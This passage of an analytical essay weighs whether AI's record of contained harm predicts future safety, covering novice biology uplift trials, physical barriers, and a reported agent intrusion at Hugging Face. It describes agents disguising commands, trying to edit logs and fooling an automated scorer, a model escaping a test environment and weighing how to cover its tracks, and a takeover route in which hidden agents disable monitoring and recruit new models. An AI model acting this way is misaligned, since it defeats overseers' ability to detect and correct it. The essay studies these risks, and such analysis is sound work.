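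The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials in secret, and used models without the safety filters that would normally block some of their questions. But they couldn't study at home or ask a friend for help. Because the participants were novices, the trial provides no direct evidence about trained biologists, who could spot a bad answer and would need much less help.

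Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the study found that AI made novices five times as successful. A fivefold effect is well outside the range that the 2025 trial supports. The forecast risk also rises much less than the novices' success, presumably because the other steps needed to cause an outbreak would still have to succeed.

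### Aum Shinrikyo

The standard historical case for the importance of tacit knowledge is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had tens of millions of dollars, several years and members with scientific degrees. Its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax are not known to have killed anyone, and the anthrax was a strain used in vaccines. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, counting victims who died years later, and injured thousands more. But the factory that was supposed to make sarin by the tonne never worked as planned.

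Aum is good evidence that money and textbooks aren't enough to make a weapon. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because several things went wrong at once. The group worked in secret, its leader interfered, and it prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. Using a harmless strain was also not a failure of manual skill. It looks more like the mistake of the Active Site participants who carefully assembled the wrong DNA, and a knowledgeable adviser might catch this type of mistake.

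Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members of Aum, compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty. On that view, Aum's low death toll owed as much to luck as to the difficulty of the task. Still, the toll was tiny compared with a million deaths, and sarin, unlike a contagious pathogen, does not replicate.

### Video, contractors and robots

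Some biosecurity researchers think tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier than it sounds. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish manual techniques, which people can learn in days with supervision or weeks without, from expert judgement, which takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to biological harm require only the manual techniques. Students routinely learn these, and about 131,500 people received biology degrees in the United States in 2022.

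The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on touch and a trained eye. But about 94% of all participants, who unlike biology graduates had no teachers, still had not completed the full sequence after eight weeks of practice on most weekdays.

Video alone was not enough to replace a teacher in the trial. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, but most participants failed even though they could watch as many videos as they liked. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration conveys this kind of skill better than text, and that tools such as augmented reality could make AI more useful to novices. An assistant that watched a person's hands and corrected mistakes as they worked would be closer to a supervisor than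 anything in the trial, where 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture.

Someone without laboratory skill could also pay a contract laboratory to do the work, but the professionals there might recognise the plan. A test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that suppliers don't always notice what they are helping to make. In the test, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. The pieces would still have to be assembled into a virus, and assembling DNA was one of the tasks that most of the novices failed.

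Automated laboratories can even remove the people who might notice a problem. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and ran standard chemical reactions, though a person moved samples between some of the machines. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed about 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock but still need students to fix faults.

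A robot can replace a steady hand, but someone must decide what to do when an experiment fails, and AI is still unreliable at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug and genetics research and asked each to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Their weakness therefore looks more like poor judgement than missing knowledge, and it may not last long.

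AI's effect on ordinary research is similarly uneven. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. These scientists have training and legitimate access to equipment, suppliers and colleagues. If AI has not yet sped up their experiments much, it probably hasn't made an untrained person working in secret very dangerous either. The comparison is less reassuring for automated laboratories, because anyone who gets past a company's checks can use the same laboratory as its honest customers.

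## Whether the barriers to physical harm will last

More capable AI has already weakened several obstacles to physical harm. Models have moved industrial equipment in a laboratory, and they make fewer mistakes about biology than they did in 2025. Premise 2 holds only if at least one obstacle remains when AI is far more capable and far more widely used.

The fullest case that some barriers will last is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control of it. The essay leaves out military AI. It also describes what they consider the median outcome, so a catastrophe could be unlikely on their view but still likely enough to worry about.

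### Physical processes take time

Concrete takes days to set and a drug trial has to wait for its patients, however good the planning. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Each version of a car's software had to be safe enough for real roads before it could collect the data needed to improve the next. They expect similarly slow progress on anything that requires experiments on people or organisations, because societies will not let developers scale up such experiments quickly.

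The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, disputes the example of self-driving cars in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the roads can't be the reason self-driving cars took twenty years. The software was slow to learn because it needed far more examples than a person does, and future systems may need fewer. This is a good argument about learning a skill, but it works less well for laboratory experiments. Cell cultures grow at the same rate however quickly a system learns, though a system that learns quickly may need fewer of them.

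How much the delay protects us depends on what the harm requires. Someone who wanted to create a new pathogen would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Power grids and fleets of cars already exist, so someone who wanted to misuse them would mainly have to learn how they work.

A delay also prevents harm only if somebody uses the time. Suppose a dangerous project takes five years instead of one. If the authorities have a 30% chance of discovering it in any given year, the extra time reduces its chance of escaping notice from 70% to about 17%. If they have only a 2% chance each year, the reduction is from 98% to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why slow physical processes offer little protection unless people are looking for dangerous projects.

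### Slow adoption in critical industries

Companies and public bodies are cautious about new technology when mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor once listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of the software relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital software, shows the reason for caution. It was designed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the infection.

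"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that an AI system has to behave well on less important tasks before it is given more access. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and the robot broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. Unsafe companies also tend to lose out to safer ones. Cruise lost its licence to run robotaxis and fell behind Waymo, which had been more careful.

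The AI Futures Project replies that this describes the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones determine the pace of adoption. The group acknowledged in 2025 that there were still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but it cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions having decided on its use. AI use among lawyers rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI at least several times a week, and in mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. The group concedes that industry has more barriers, especially where adoption requires building robots and refitting factories.

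These two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Most of the rapid adoption gives AI influence over people, who can ignore its advice. Direct control of machinery has spread more slowly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens criticizes the essay but agrees that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow. So there is evidence of a barrier, at least for now, against accidents with machines that a company has put under AI control.

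Limited adoption of AI offers much less protection against attackers, because an intruder can use AI against a victim that hasn't adopted it. This year, AI-written scripts have been probing Siemens controllers at factories and utilities that may use no AI.

Competition could also weaken the barrier. A company gets more work out of an agent that can act without waiting for permission, so it has a reason to give the agent more access even if nobody intends any harm. Narayanan and Kapoor write that when a human must approve every action, in most settings either the approver becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses to a competitor with a less safe system. They put more trust in audits, automatic cut-offs and limits on what each system can access.

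They also expect regulation to stop races to the bottom, as it eventually did in mining and aviation, by making companies pay for the accidents they cause. That works when people can tell who caused an accident. They give social media as a counterexample, because researchers still argue about whether the products caused the harm blamed on them. Harm from a chatbot's advice or a hospital's ranking formula is much harder to trace than a robotaxi crash, so companies may feel little pressure to prevent it.

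### Calculating power and physical power

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues that the power to calculate does not by itself give a machine power over the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent the step from capability to power, for instance by giving each system access only to what it needs for its task.

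The 2023 essay in Noema adds that AI depends on people to survive, because people mine the metals, build the chip factories, run the power plants and lay the cables. The essay concludes that a superintelligent system would understand this and try to preserve humanity. Before it could do without us, somebody would have to automate that whole supply chain, and we would see each step happen. The essay also predicts that robotics will keep advancing far more slowly than AI software.

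AI systems' dependence on people would restrain only a system that plans ahead and aims to keep running, not a faulty one or one that a terrorist was using. Even capable agents might not consider this dependence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the agents in the data she saw barely thought about humans at all. The argument is also about extinction, whereas a catastrophe that killed a million people would leave more than eight billion to run the mines and power plants.

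AI systems are becoming more able to act in the world. Even without a body, an agent with a bank account can hire people, and software might do any job that a person can do from home. Robots will let AI do more. Patel has no doubt that they will come, but thinks they may not be in wide use until the late 2030s or the 2040s. A barrier that lasts fifteen years would help, but premise 2 requires one that lasts longer.

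Persuasion is another way to turn capability into power. Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments so far don't settle this. AI has beaten professional canvassers at raising donations, but people often give to charity willingly, and signing a petition requires no sacrifice.

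Weapons are a clear exception to the argument. The Noema researchers grant that an AI system in control of nuclear or biological weapons could kill millions, and that a flawed, fairly stupid system might be more likely to do so than a superintelligent one. *AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military uses, so neither essay argues that the barriers will last in the one field where governments would be giving AI systems physical power that already exists.

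### Defenders also have AI

Better AI helps defenders as well as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Google, which added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software. Defenders can search their own systems this way and fix the flaws before anyone attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to favour defenders in many fields, and would judge AI's danger by the balance between attack and defence in each field rather than by its ability to attack alone.

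They also doubt that developers can build a model that refuses every harmful request, because harm depends on context the model can't see, such as whether a persuasive email will be used for marketing or fraud. So they would rather strengthen defenses at the points an attack has to pass through, such as email filters, browsers and the companies that make DNA to order.

Limiting models' cybersecurity abilities to stop attackers can also leave defenders without them, as happened at Hugging Face. Platformer reports that the company's staff had to fall back on Chinese models, and that the Trump administration had made US companies restrict these abilities as a condition of release. Meanwhile, the attacking models were running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards. More than 40 companies and organisations, led by Nvidia, then formed an alliance to share open security tools, though Platformer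 regards it mainly as a lobbying effort for open models.

Even with full access to the best models, some targets are much easier to defend than others. AI can find security flaws for both a cloud company and a waterworks. The cloud company can install a fix within hours, but the waterworks may have twenty-year-old controllers, no security staff, and no chance to update anything until the next planned shutdown. In biology the delay between designing a defense and having it in place is even longer, since a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture even if somebody designs it in an afternoon.

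The worst-defended targets don't necessarily determine how bad the harm gets. A small town's waterworks is poorly defended, but losing it would not be a catastrophe, and national grid operators usually have far more to spend on security. The danger lies in equipment that thousands of small operators share, because the same flaw would be present at all of them. For premise 2, defensive AI looks like a real barrier for well-run software companies but an unreliable one for old machinery.

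### Whether an action can be undone

Mistakes on computers are unusually easy to limit. A company can test a command on a copy of its system, require approval before running it, log what happens, and restore a backup if something goes wrong. Physical actions have only rough equivalents of these safeguards. A simulator never matches the real road exactly, and a robot's log records sensor readings, which may be wrong. Stopping a machine can itself be dangerous, since a drone that stops in mid-air can fall on people below. Some physical harms, including death, can't be reversed.

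If this difference explains why digital harms have stayed small, it weakens the argument from contained harm. Hugging Face recovered by rebuilding its machines and replacing its credentials. Backups of that kind may be a lasting barrier to data loss, provided an intruder can't reach them, but they can't reverse injuries or deaths. Anyone who used the digital record to predict physical failures would be assuming a protection that doesn't exist for them.

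Digital harm is not always easier to undo than physical harm, though. Nobody can make a thief forget stolen records, and a log is useful only if it is accurate. In the Hugging Face attack, about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained commands disguised as other commands. The agents also looked for ways to edit their logs, although Cotra told Patel that the investigators did not see them succeed in the days they studied. Physical damage can often be repaired. Engineers can close a breaker, and Iran replaced its centrifuges.

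How long a harm lasts is also separate from how far it spreads. A robot's mistake may injure someone permanently, but the harm usually stops there, while a software mistake can affect millions of accounts in a second and be reversed within days. Giving AI control of more machines should therefore make the average failure worse, but it won't necessarily make any failure catastrophic. A catastrophe would require the same fault in a great many machines at once, or something like a pathogen that spreads on its own.

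Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing AI systems so that people can undo any change the systems make, and so that the systems enter a safe state when they malfunction. They point to the curbs on automated trading that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour. Exchanges could halt trading, and they also cancelled some of the worst trades. An operator can build similar pauses into a chemical plant or a warehouse, but not into every job we might give a machine.

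### An AI company as the way in

The barriers discussed so far mostly stand between an AI system and a machine it isn't supposed to control. Cotra describes a route to catastrophe in which people hand over that control themselves. It begins inside a leading AI company with a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

In her account to Patel, agents with an employee's level of access start new agents that no human knows about and switch off their monitoring. Because AI companies train new models every few weeks, the hidden group can try to recruit each one by sending it instructions or tampering with its training data. The company is in a hurry and gives more and more of its research to AI, until the hidden group controls how future systems turn out. By then governments and armed forces also depend on those systems, and they later use them to run drones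 and robots. The AIs gain physical power last, from people who give it to them voluntarily to keep up with rivals.

There is some evidence for the beginning of this route. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The assessment depended on the companies' goodwill, because they could remove confidential details and could have dropped out silently. In July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Cotra wrote afterwards, as quoted by Platformer, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected agents to be capable of a hidden, lasting deployment within six months, or by around the end of February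 2027.

That "50%" is a judgement about how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not a probability. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the fact that nobody has yet seen the later steps. In November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) listed "autonomous strategic awareness" among the things that no AI system had shown. Eight months later, hundreds of agents were dividing up the work of an attack. The paper's other main point, that nobody had observed sustained AI self-improvement without human direction, does not depend on that incident.

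The step most likely to fail is staying hidden long enough. The agents with administrator access in July were so noisy that OpenAI's security staff shut them down very quickly. A secret group would have to avoid that mistake for months or years, through repeated security checks and many new models, any one of which might expose it. If the company had even a 10% chance of discovering the group each month, the group would have about a 28% chance of staying hidden for a year and an 8% chance of staying hidden for two.

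Cotra reasonably argues in response that the agents were noisy because they expected an automated scorer to check their work, and that they would have been quieter if they had expected a person. The company would also use AI to look for the intruders. Her own team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the investigators wrote that if the model had lied, "we are not confident we would have detected it", according to Platformer. Today's agents also make so many unintentional mistakes that an act of sabotage might look like one.

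The monthly chance of discovery might be well below 10%, and might fall as the hidden group gained control of the monitoring. But it might also rise. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can examine a model's internal workings, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. Nobody has measured this chance. Cotra accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice, but doesn't think it's obvious that they would discover a process that took twice as long.

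The final step is also uncertain, because controlling an AI company would not by itself give anyone control of an army. Governments would also have to give the company's models real authority over weapons and keep no independent way of overruling them. The military contracts show that governments want to use AI, but not that they would give up that much control.

### Many small disruptions

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how AI could cause a catastrophe without taking over. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one very powerful system causes a sudden disaster, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover until some event causes a collapse that it can't reverse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where no single emission does much damage.

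Her illustration is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, attackers use insecure household devices to attack infrastructure, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people don't believe official advice, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that governments are too distracted to stop. An incident database would list most of the harms before the cyberattack as contained.

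Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, noting that COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But COVID-19 is also evidence against her view, since it killed millions of people and strained almost every institution on Earth without causing an irreversible collapse. Shocks can weaken a society, but they can also leave it better prepared. Companies repair flaws after an attack, and Ukraine's grid operators gained experience from each attack on the grid.

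The step from many disruptions to irreversible collapse is therefore the weakest in Kasirzadeh's account. She acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedback loops and test the models against history and experiments, and that it is unclear which warning signs would show that a threshold was near.

Her example also makes the accumulation look more important than it is. In the Lloyd's scenario, a blackout in one part of the United States cost enough to pass the $100 billion threshold, so her trigger, an attack that blacks out three continents, would probably count as a catastrophe even in a healthy society. Accumulation may matter more for how a society copes afterwards. A blackout that kills few people in a country with trusted authorities and working hospitals could kill far more in one without them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about many of the same trends and think they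 are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Limited reach and a lasting barrier predict different outcomes as AI systems gain access to more machines and people. Several observations would help researchers tell which explanation is right.

| What to observe | Expected if limited reach explains the record | Expected if a lasting barrier does | Known so far |
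|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm per incident, by level of access | Rises with access | Levels off | Individual cases only |
| Attack tests on industrial equipment | Success spreads from moving equipment to damaging it | Success stops at independent safety devices | Models can move equipment in a laboratory |
| AI control of machinery in critical industries | Serious accidents rise as control spreads | Accidents stay small and local | Adoption still slow outside vehicles |
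| Rogue deployments inside AI companies | They last longer and reach further | Staff keep finding them early | Small ones plausible in early 2026, according to METR |
| Automation of mines, chip factories and power plants | AI systems need people less each year | People remain essential | The whole chain still depends on people |

The most direct test would be to compare harm across levels of access, but incident collections don't seem to record how much access each system had. The individual cases give mixed evidence. Agents at Hugging Face and OpenAI had high-level access and did little damage, and 80,000 Hours notes that the incidents discovered since then were also mild. This is evidence against the idea that access alone determines harm, but it doesn't show that a barrier exists, because the agents had no reason to do more damage and no machinery to do it with.

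Robotaxis come closer to a test, since the software has complete control of a heavy machine among pedestrians. Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Giving software control of a machine evidently doesn't lead to disaster when a company spends many years testing one narrow system. But this record comes from careful adoption, so we can infer little from it about a general-purpose agent that a company put in charge of a plant after a month's trial.

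The same problem would affect any simple comparison across incidents. Companies tend to give the most access to the systems they have tested most, so harm might stay level as access rises even if access itself increased the risk. A fairer comparison would follow one system before and after its owner gave it more access, and count near misses as well as injuries.

METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment of AI companies in late 2026. If it found that agents could by then sustain a rogue deployment despite serious attempts to remove it, the first half of Cotra's route would look much more plausible, but the finding would be little evidence of whether such agents could go on to hurt anyone.

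The clearest evidence for a lasting barrier would be a case in which an agent controlled dangerous equipment and gave it a harmful command, but a relief valve or the slowness of the process prevented damage. In this year's intrusions, agents stopped well before that point because they couldn't get past a password, a maintainer refused their code, or the target no longer seemed useful.

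## What a harmless loss of control says about future ones

In the Hugging Face intrusion, an AI company lost control of hundreds of agents and nobody got hurt. Cowen set out three possible reactions in *The optimal Bayesian update?* (Marginal Revolution, July 2026). People might worry more because the attack came sooner and was more dramatic than they had expected. They might worry less because a Chinese model seemed to have done well as a defender, or because, as far as anyone could tell, "absolutely no one was harmed".

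Cowen called the net effect "indeterminate" and complained that few people were paying much attention to the second and third reactions. He treated the lack of harm as one reason for reassurance but didn't conclude that the overall risk is low, so his position is more cautious than the argument from contained harm. By 1 September he sounded more impatient with the alarm. In a post excerpted in Society Speaks' *The Hugging Face hack* (2026), he wrote that some people were taking the hack "in very dramatic fashion". The technology newsletter Stratechery also found the lessons "more encouraging than people realize".

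### The cough, the bomb and the hurricane

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, correctly replied that the second reaction rests on a misunderstanding. The Chinese model read the records after the attack and explained some technical details, but it didn't stop the agents or work out who had sent them. Alexander's summary that the attackers got everything they wanted is less accurate, because the agents were looking for details of a check that OpenAI's test didn't have. Hugging Face's alerts also detected the intrusion, so part of its defence worked.

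Alexander answers the third reaction with three comparisons. A doctor tells you that you have early-stage cancer, and the first symptom you notice is a mild cough. Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, and the first bomb hits an empty part of a battleship. A hurricane is coming, and its outermost cloud brings light rain. In each case you learn that the danger is real and that its first effect was mild. Alexander thinks the mildness should hardly reassure you, either because the danger will grow or because it will have many more chances to hurt you.

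This reply accepts premise 1, that the harm has been small, and disputes premise 3, the step from a record of small harms to a forecast of small harms. But each comparison works only because we already know that premise 2 is false in that case. Doctors have watched tumours grow in millions of patients, and everyone knows what a bomb does when it hits a crowded deck. By contrast, if explorers found an unknown snake whose venom many people feared was deadly, and the first person it bit got only a rash, they would learn a good deal from that one bite. The comparisons show that a mild first case means little when the danger is familiar, but they can't show that losing control of an AI system is a familiar danger.

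Alexander answers that it is familiar enough. He argues that people already know how harmful hacking can be and that AI keeps getting better at it. The history of hacking is less alarming than this suggests. NotPetya, malware that Russia's military released in 2017, is usually considered the costliest cyberattack so far, and the US government put the damage at about $10 billion, a tenth of the threshold for a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends mostly on AI's improvement, and the dispute over premise 2 is about whether that improvement will lead to much greater physical harm.

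A weaker form of Cowen's third reaction holds. A harmless outcome is some evidence of safety, because it is at least slightly more likely if something lasting limits the damage. Anyone who predicted that the first large group of escaped agents would kill people was wrong and should take that into account. Cowen also has a point about method, since a person who counts only the frightening half of an event will end up too worried. But he doesn't say in his post how much each half should count.

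### How far one event should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work this out. It compares two explanations by asking how likely each one made the evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, where 1 to 1 means 50% and 9 to 1 means 90%:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the first explanation is true ÷ chance of it if the second is true)

Suppose someone considers limited reach and a lasting barrier equally likely explanations for why AI has done so little physical damage. Suppose also that a first loss of control would be harmless 90% of the time if limited reach is the explanation and 98% of the time if a lasting barrier is. All these inputs are invented. If the first loss of control is then harmless, the odds for limited reach fall from 1 to about 0.92 (0.90 divided by 0.98), which lowers its probability from 50% to 47.9%.

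The change is tiny because a harmless outcome was likely under both explanations. Even if a lasting barrier made a harmless outcome certain, the probability of limited reach would still be 47.4%.

The fact that the event happened at all can matter far more. Suppose an incident of this kind is 50% likely if agents are prone to break rules to succeed and 5% likely if they are not. Seeing one happen then multiplies by ten the odds that agents are prone to this, which raises a starting probability of 50% to about 91% and one of 10% to about 53%.

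These two results concern how agents behave and what limits the damage. A catastrophe would require both that agents are prone to misbehave and that only their limited reach has kept the harm small. If these two conditions are independent and each starts at 50%, the probability of both starts at 25%. After the incident, their probabilities are 91% and 47.9%, so the probability of both is about 44%. With these inputs, a harmless loss of control is a reason to worry more about future ones.

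Other inputs would vindicate Cowen.

| Inputs | Worrying case before the incident | After |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 43.5% |
| Under limited reach, a first incident would be harmless only 10% of the time | 25% | 8.4% |
| An incident is 50% likely even if agents are not prone to misbehave | 25% | 23.9% |
| The person was already 99% sure that agents are prone to misbehave | 49.5% | 47.8% |

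The second row describes someone who expected almost any loss of control to end in serious harm, and who should be much relieved by a harmless one. But that expectation is odd under limited reach, since the agents had no machinery to do the harm with. With the first row's other inputs unchanged, the worrying case would become less likely overall only if the chance of a harmless incident under limited reach were below about 37%.

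The third row is close to the sceptics' view. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not restricted its agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. If careless testing would have produced the incident whatever the agents were like, the incident is no evidence about them, and only the lack of harm is informative. Carelessness clearly contributed. According to Mint Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that its monitors of the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody was running them during the tests.

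OpenAI also ran tens of thousands of agents, and with enough runs even a well-behaved model will probably break a rule somewhere. An isolated slip would not explain why about 700 agents joined one attack, but those agents were in touch with each other, so they are not 700 separate pieces of evidence. The 5% in the example is probably too low and the 50% in the third row too high. At 20%, the probability of the worrying case would still rise from 25% to about 34%.

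The fourth row implies that, on these inputs, anyone who was more than about 95% sure that agents would misbehave should become very slightly less worried, because the only surprise left for them was that nobody got hurt. Alexander writes that he finds it hard to understand people who changed their minds because of the incident, since it was exactly what they should have expected. He quotes a typical reaction from someone this confident, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone and says he has imagined such events so often that they no longer affect him.

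The economist Joshua Gans started from the opposite position, as an optimist who wanted to wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. In Gans (2026), *It's worse*, he writes that the evidence has arrived much sooner than he imagined. Hugging Face bore real costs, as he notes, but they were small, and he changed his mind mainly because of how the agents had behaved. The rule should work this way for someone who had thought such behaviour unlikely.

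### Two readings of a near miss

People rarely do this arithmetic. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, have spent years testing how people react when a disaster almost happens. They call an event a near miss only if luck prevented the disaster. Their examples, in an article on PreventionWeb, are a house saved from a mudslide by a chance arrangement of trees and a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city.

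People can read such an event in two ways. On the *resilient* reading, the house stood, so it must be safer than people thought. On the *vulnerable* reading, the house nearly fell, so the owner should do something about the slope. Both readings fit the facts, and which one people choose affects what they do next.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that news of earlier near misses can lower people's sense of danger when it shouldn't. They studied decisions such as whether to buy flood insurance and whether to evacuate before a storm. Newswise reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public became less careful. In a later hurricane experiment, people who heard a near miss described as having no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard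 nothing or people who heard about a near miss with some memorable damage.

In a 2012 paper, the same three researchers found that when people treat a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimate the next danger and take greater risks. The paper's abstract appears in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

The same bias can affect how people judge managers. In an earlier experiment, Dillon and Tinsley described a fictional spacecraft manager who had skipped some checks to save time. Each participant read one of three outcomes of the same decisions: the mission went smoothly, a fault appeared but the position of the sun happened to save the craft, or the craft was lost. The participants, who included NASA staff, praised the lucky manager about as much as the one whose mission had no problems. Anyone who judges OpenAI's testing by the damage at Hugging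 Face risks the same mistake, because the company would have been equally careless if the agents had deleted customers' data.

Insulating foam came off the space shuttle's fuel tank on most flights for which engineers had good images. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, NASA managers mistakenly came to regard the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of it broke *Columbia*'s wing, and all seven astronauts died.

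Cowen's third reaction treats the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence of resilience, while Alexander's comparisons treat it as evidence of vulnerability. The experiments don't settle who is right. The researchers call inferring resilience an error because in their stories only luck averted disaster. The inference is reasonable when a safeguard prevented the disaster, as when a relief valve opens and keeps a boiler from exploding.

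Luck played some part at Hugging Face, though the agents' narrow aim mattered more. The intrusion was a true near miss for data but not a particularly near one for human life, because the agents controlled no machinery. Reading it as a narrow escape from mass death is also a mistake, though a different one from the mistake in the experiments.

### Which warnings get noticed

In debates about AI, a *warning shot* is a failure that alarms people without doing great harm. Mint Research notes that OpenAI used the phrase for the Hugging Face intrusion. Waiting for evidence, as Gans proposed, is a sensible policy if such warnings reliably come before a disaster and people reliably act on them.

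Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that recent events fit this hopeful pattern. The agents' misbehaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as support for what they call their continuity hypothesis. They also admit that in their earlier essay they paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their overconfidence about precautions matters most here, because an early warning helps only if somebody acts on it.

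Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes several warnings in the nine months before the Hugging Face intrusion that had little effect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several attacks, and Congress responded with one hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. In April Anthropic disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment. The AI-assisted theft of hundreds of millions of records from Mexican government agencies did far more damage than the Hugging Face intrusion but got much less attention.

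Digital Spirits suggests that presentation may explain much of the difference. The July incident made a good story, and the companies told the public that it mattered. That fits the hurricane experiments, in which how people heard about a near miss affected their response. It also means that public reaction is a poor measure of how dangerous an incident was.

Some warnings never reach the people who could use them. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) points out that OpenAI seems to have known for months about its agents' takeover of a German wiki without disclosing it. OpenAI also failed to act on some of the signs it saw. Fortune (2026) reports that critics asked why the company didn't stop the tests and pause training as soon as it found the agents' message board.

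### Whether capable systems would give warnings

Alexander expects the warnings to stop. He takes some comfort in the way people start paying attention once a problem becomes visible, but he argues that a superintelligent system would understand this too and avoid any failure that might alarm them.

There is some evidence that such behaviour is beginning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a test in which Claude Mythos came across the answer key. A tool Anthropic was using to turn the model's internal activity into words showed Mythos considering how to cover its tracks. In another test, though, Mythos got onto the internet and, rather than hiding its escape, posted details of it on public websites.

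Whether an agent hides its actions probably depends largely on its aims. An agent that aims only for a high score on its current task has no reason to consider whether an engineer will read its records later. The Hugging Face agents appear to have been like this, since they were trying to fool only an automated scorer. An agent with plans beyond the task would have to consider who might read its records. Cotra describes a route to catastrophe that depends on agents staying hidden inside an AI company, and she doubts that another warning this clear will come in time.

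The first systems to attempt something drastic will probably be those that most overestimate their chances of success. That makes an early, clumsy failure more likely, which is good news, but it also makes the failure a poor guide to what a more careful system would do.

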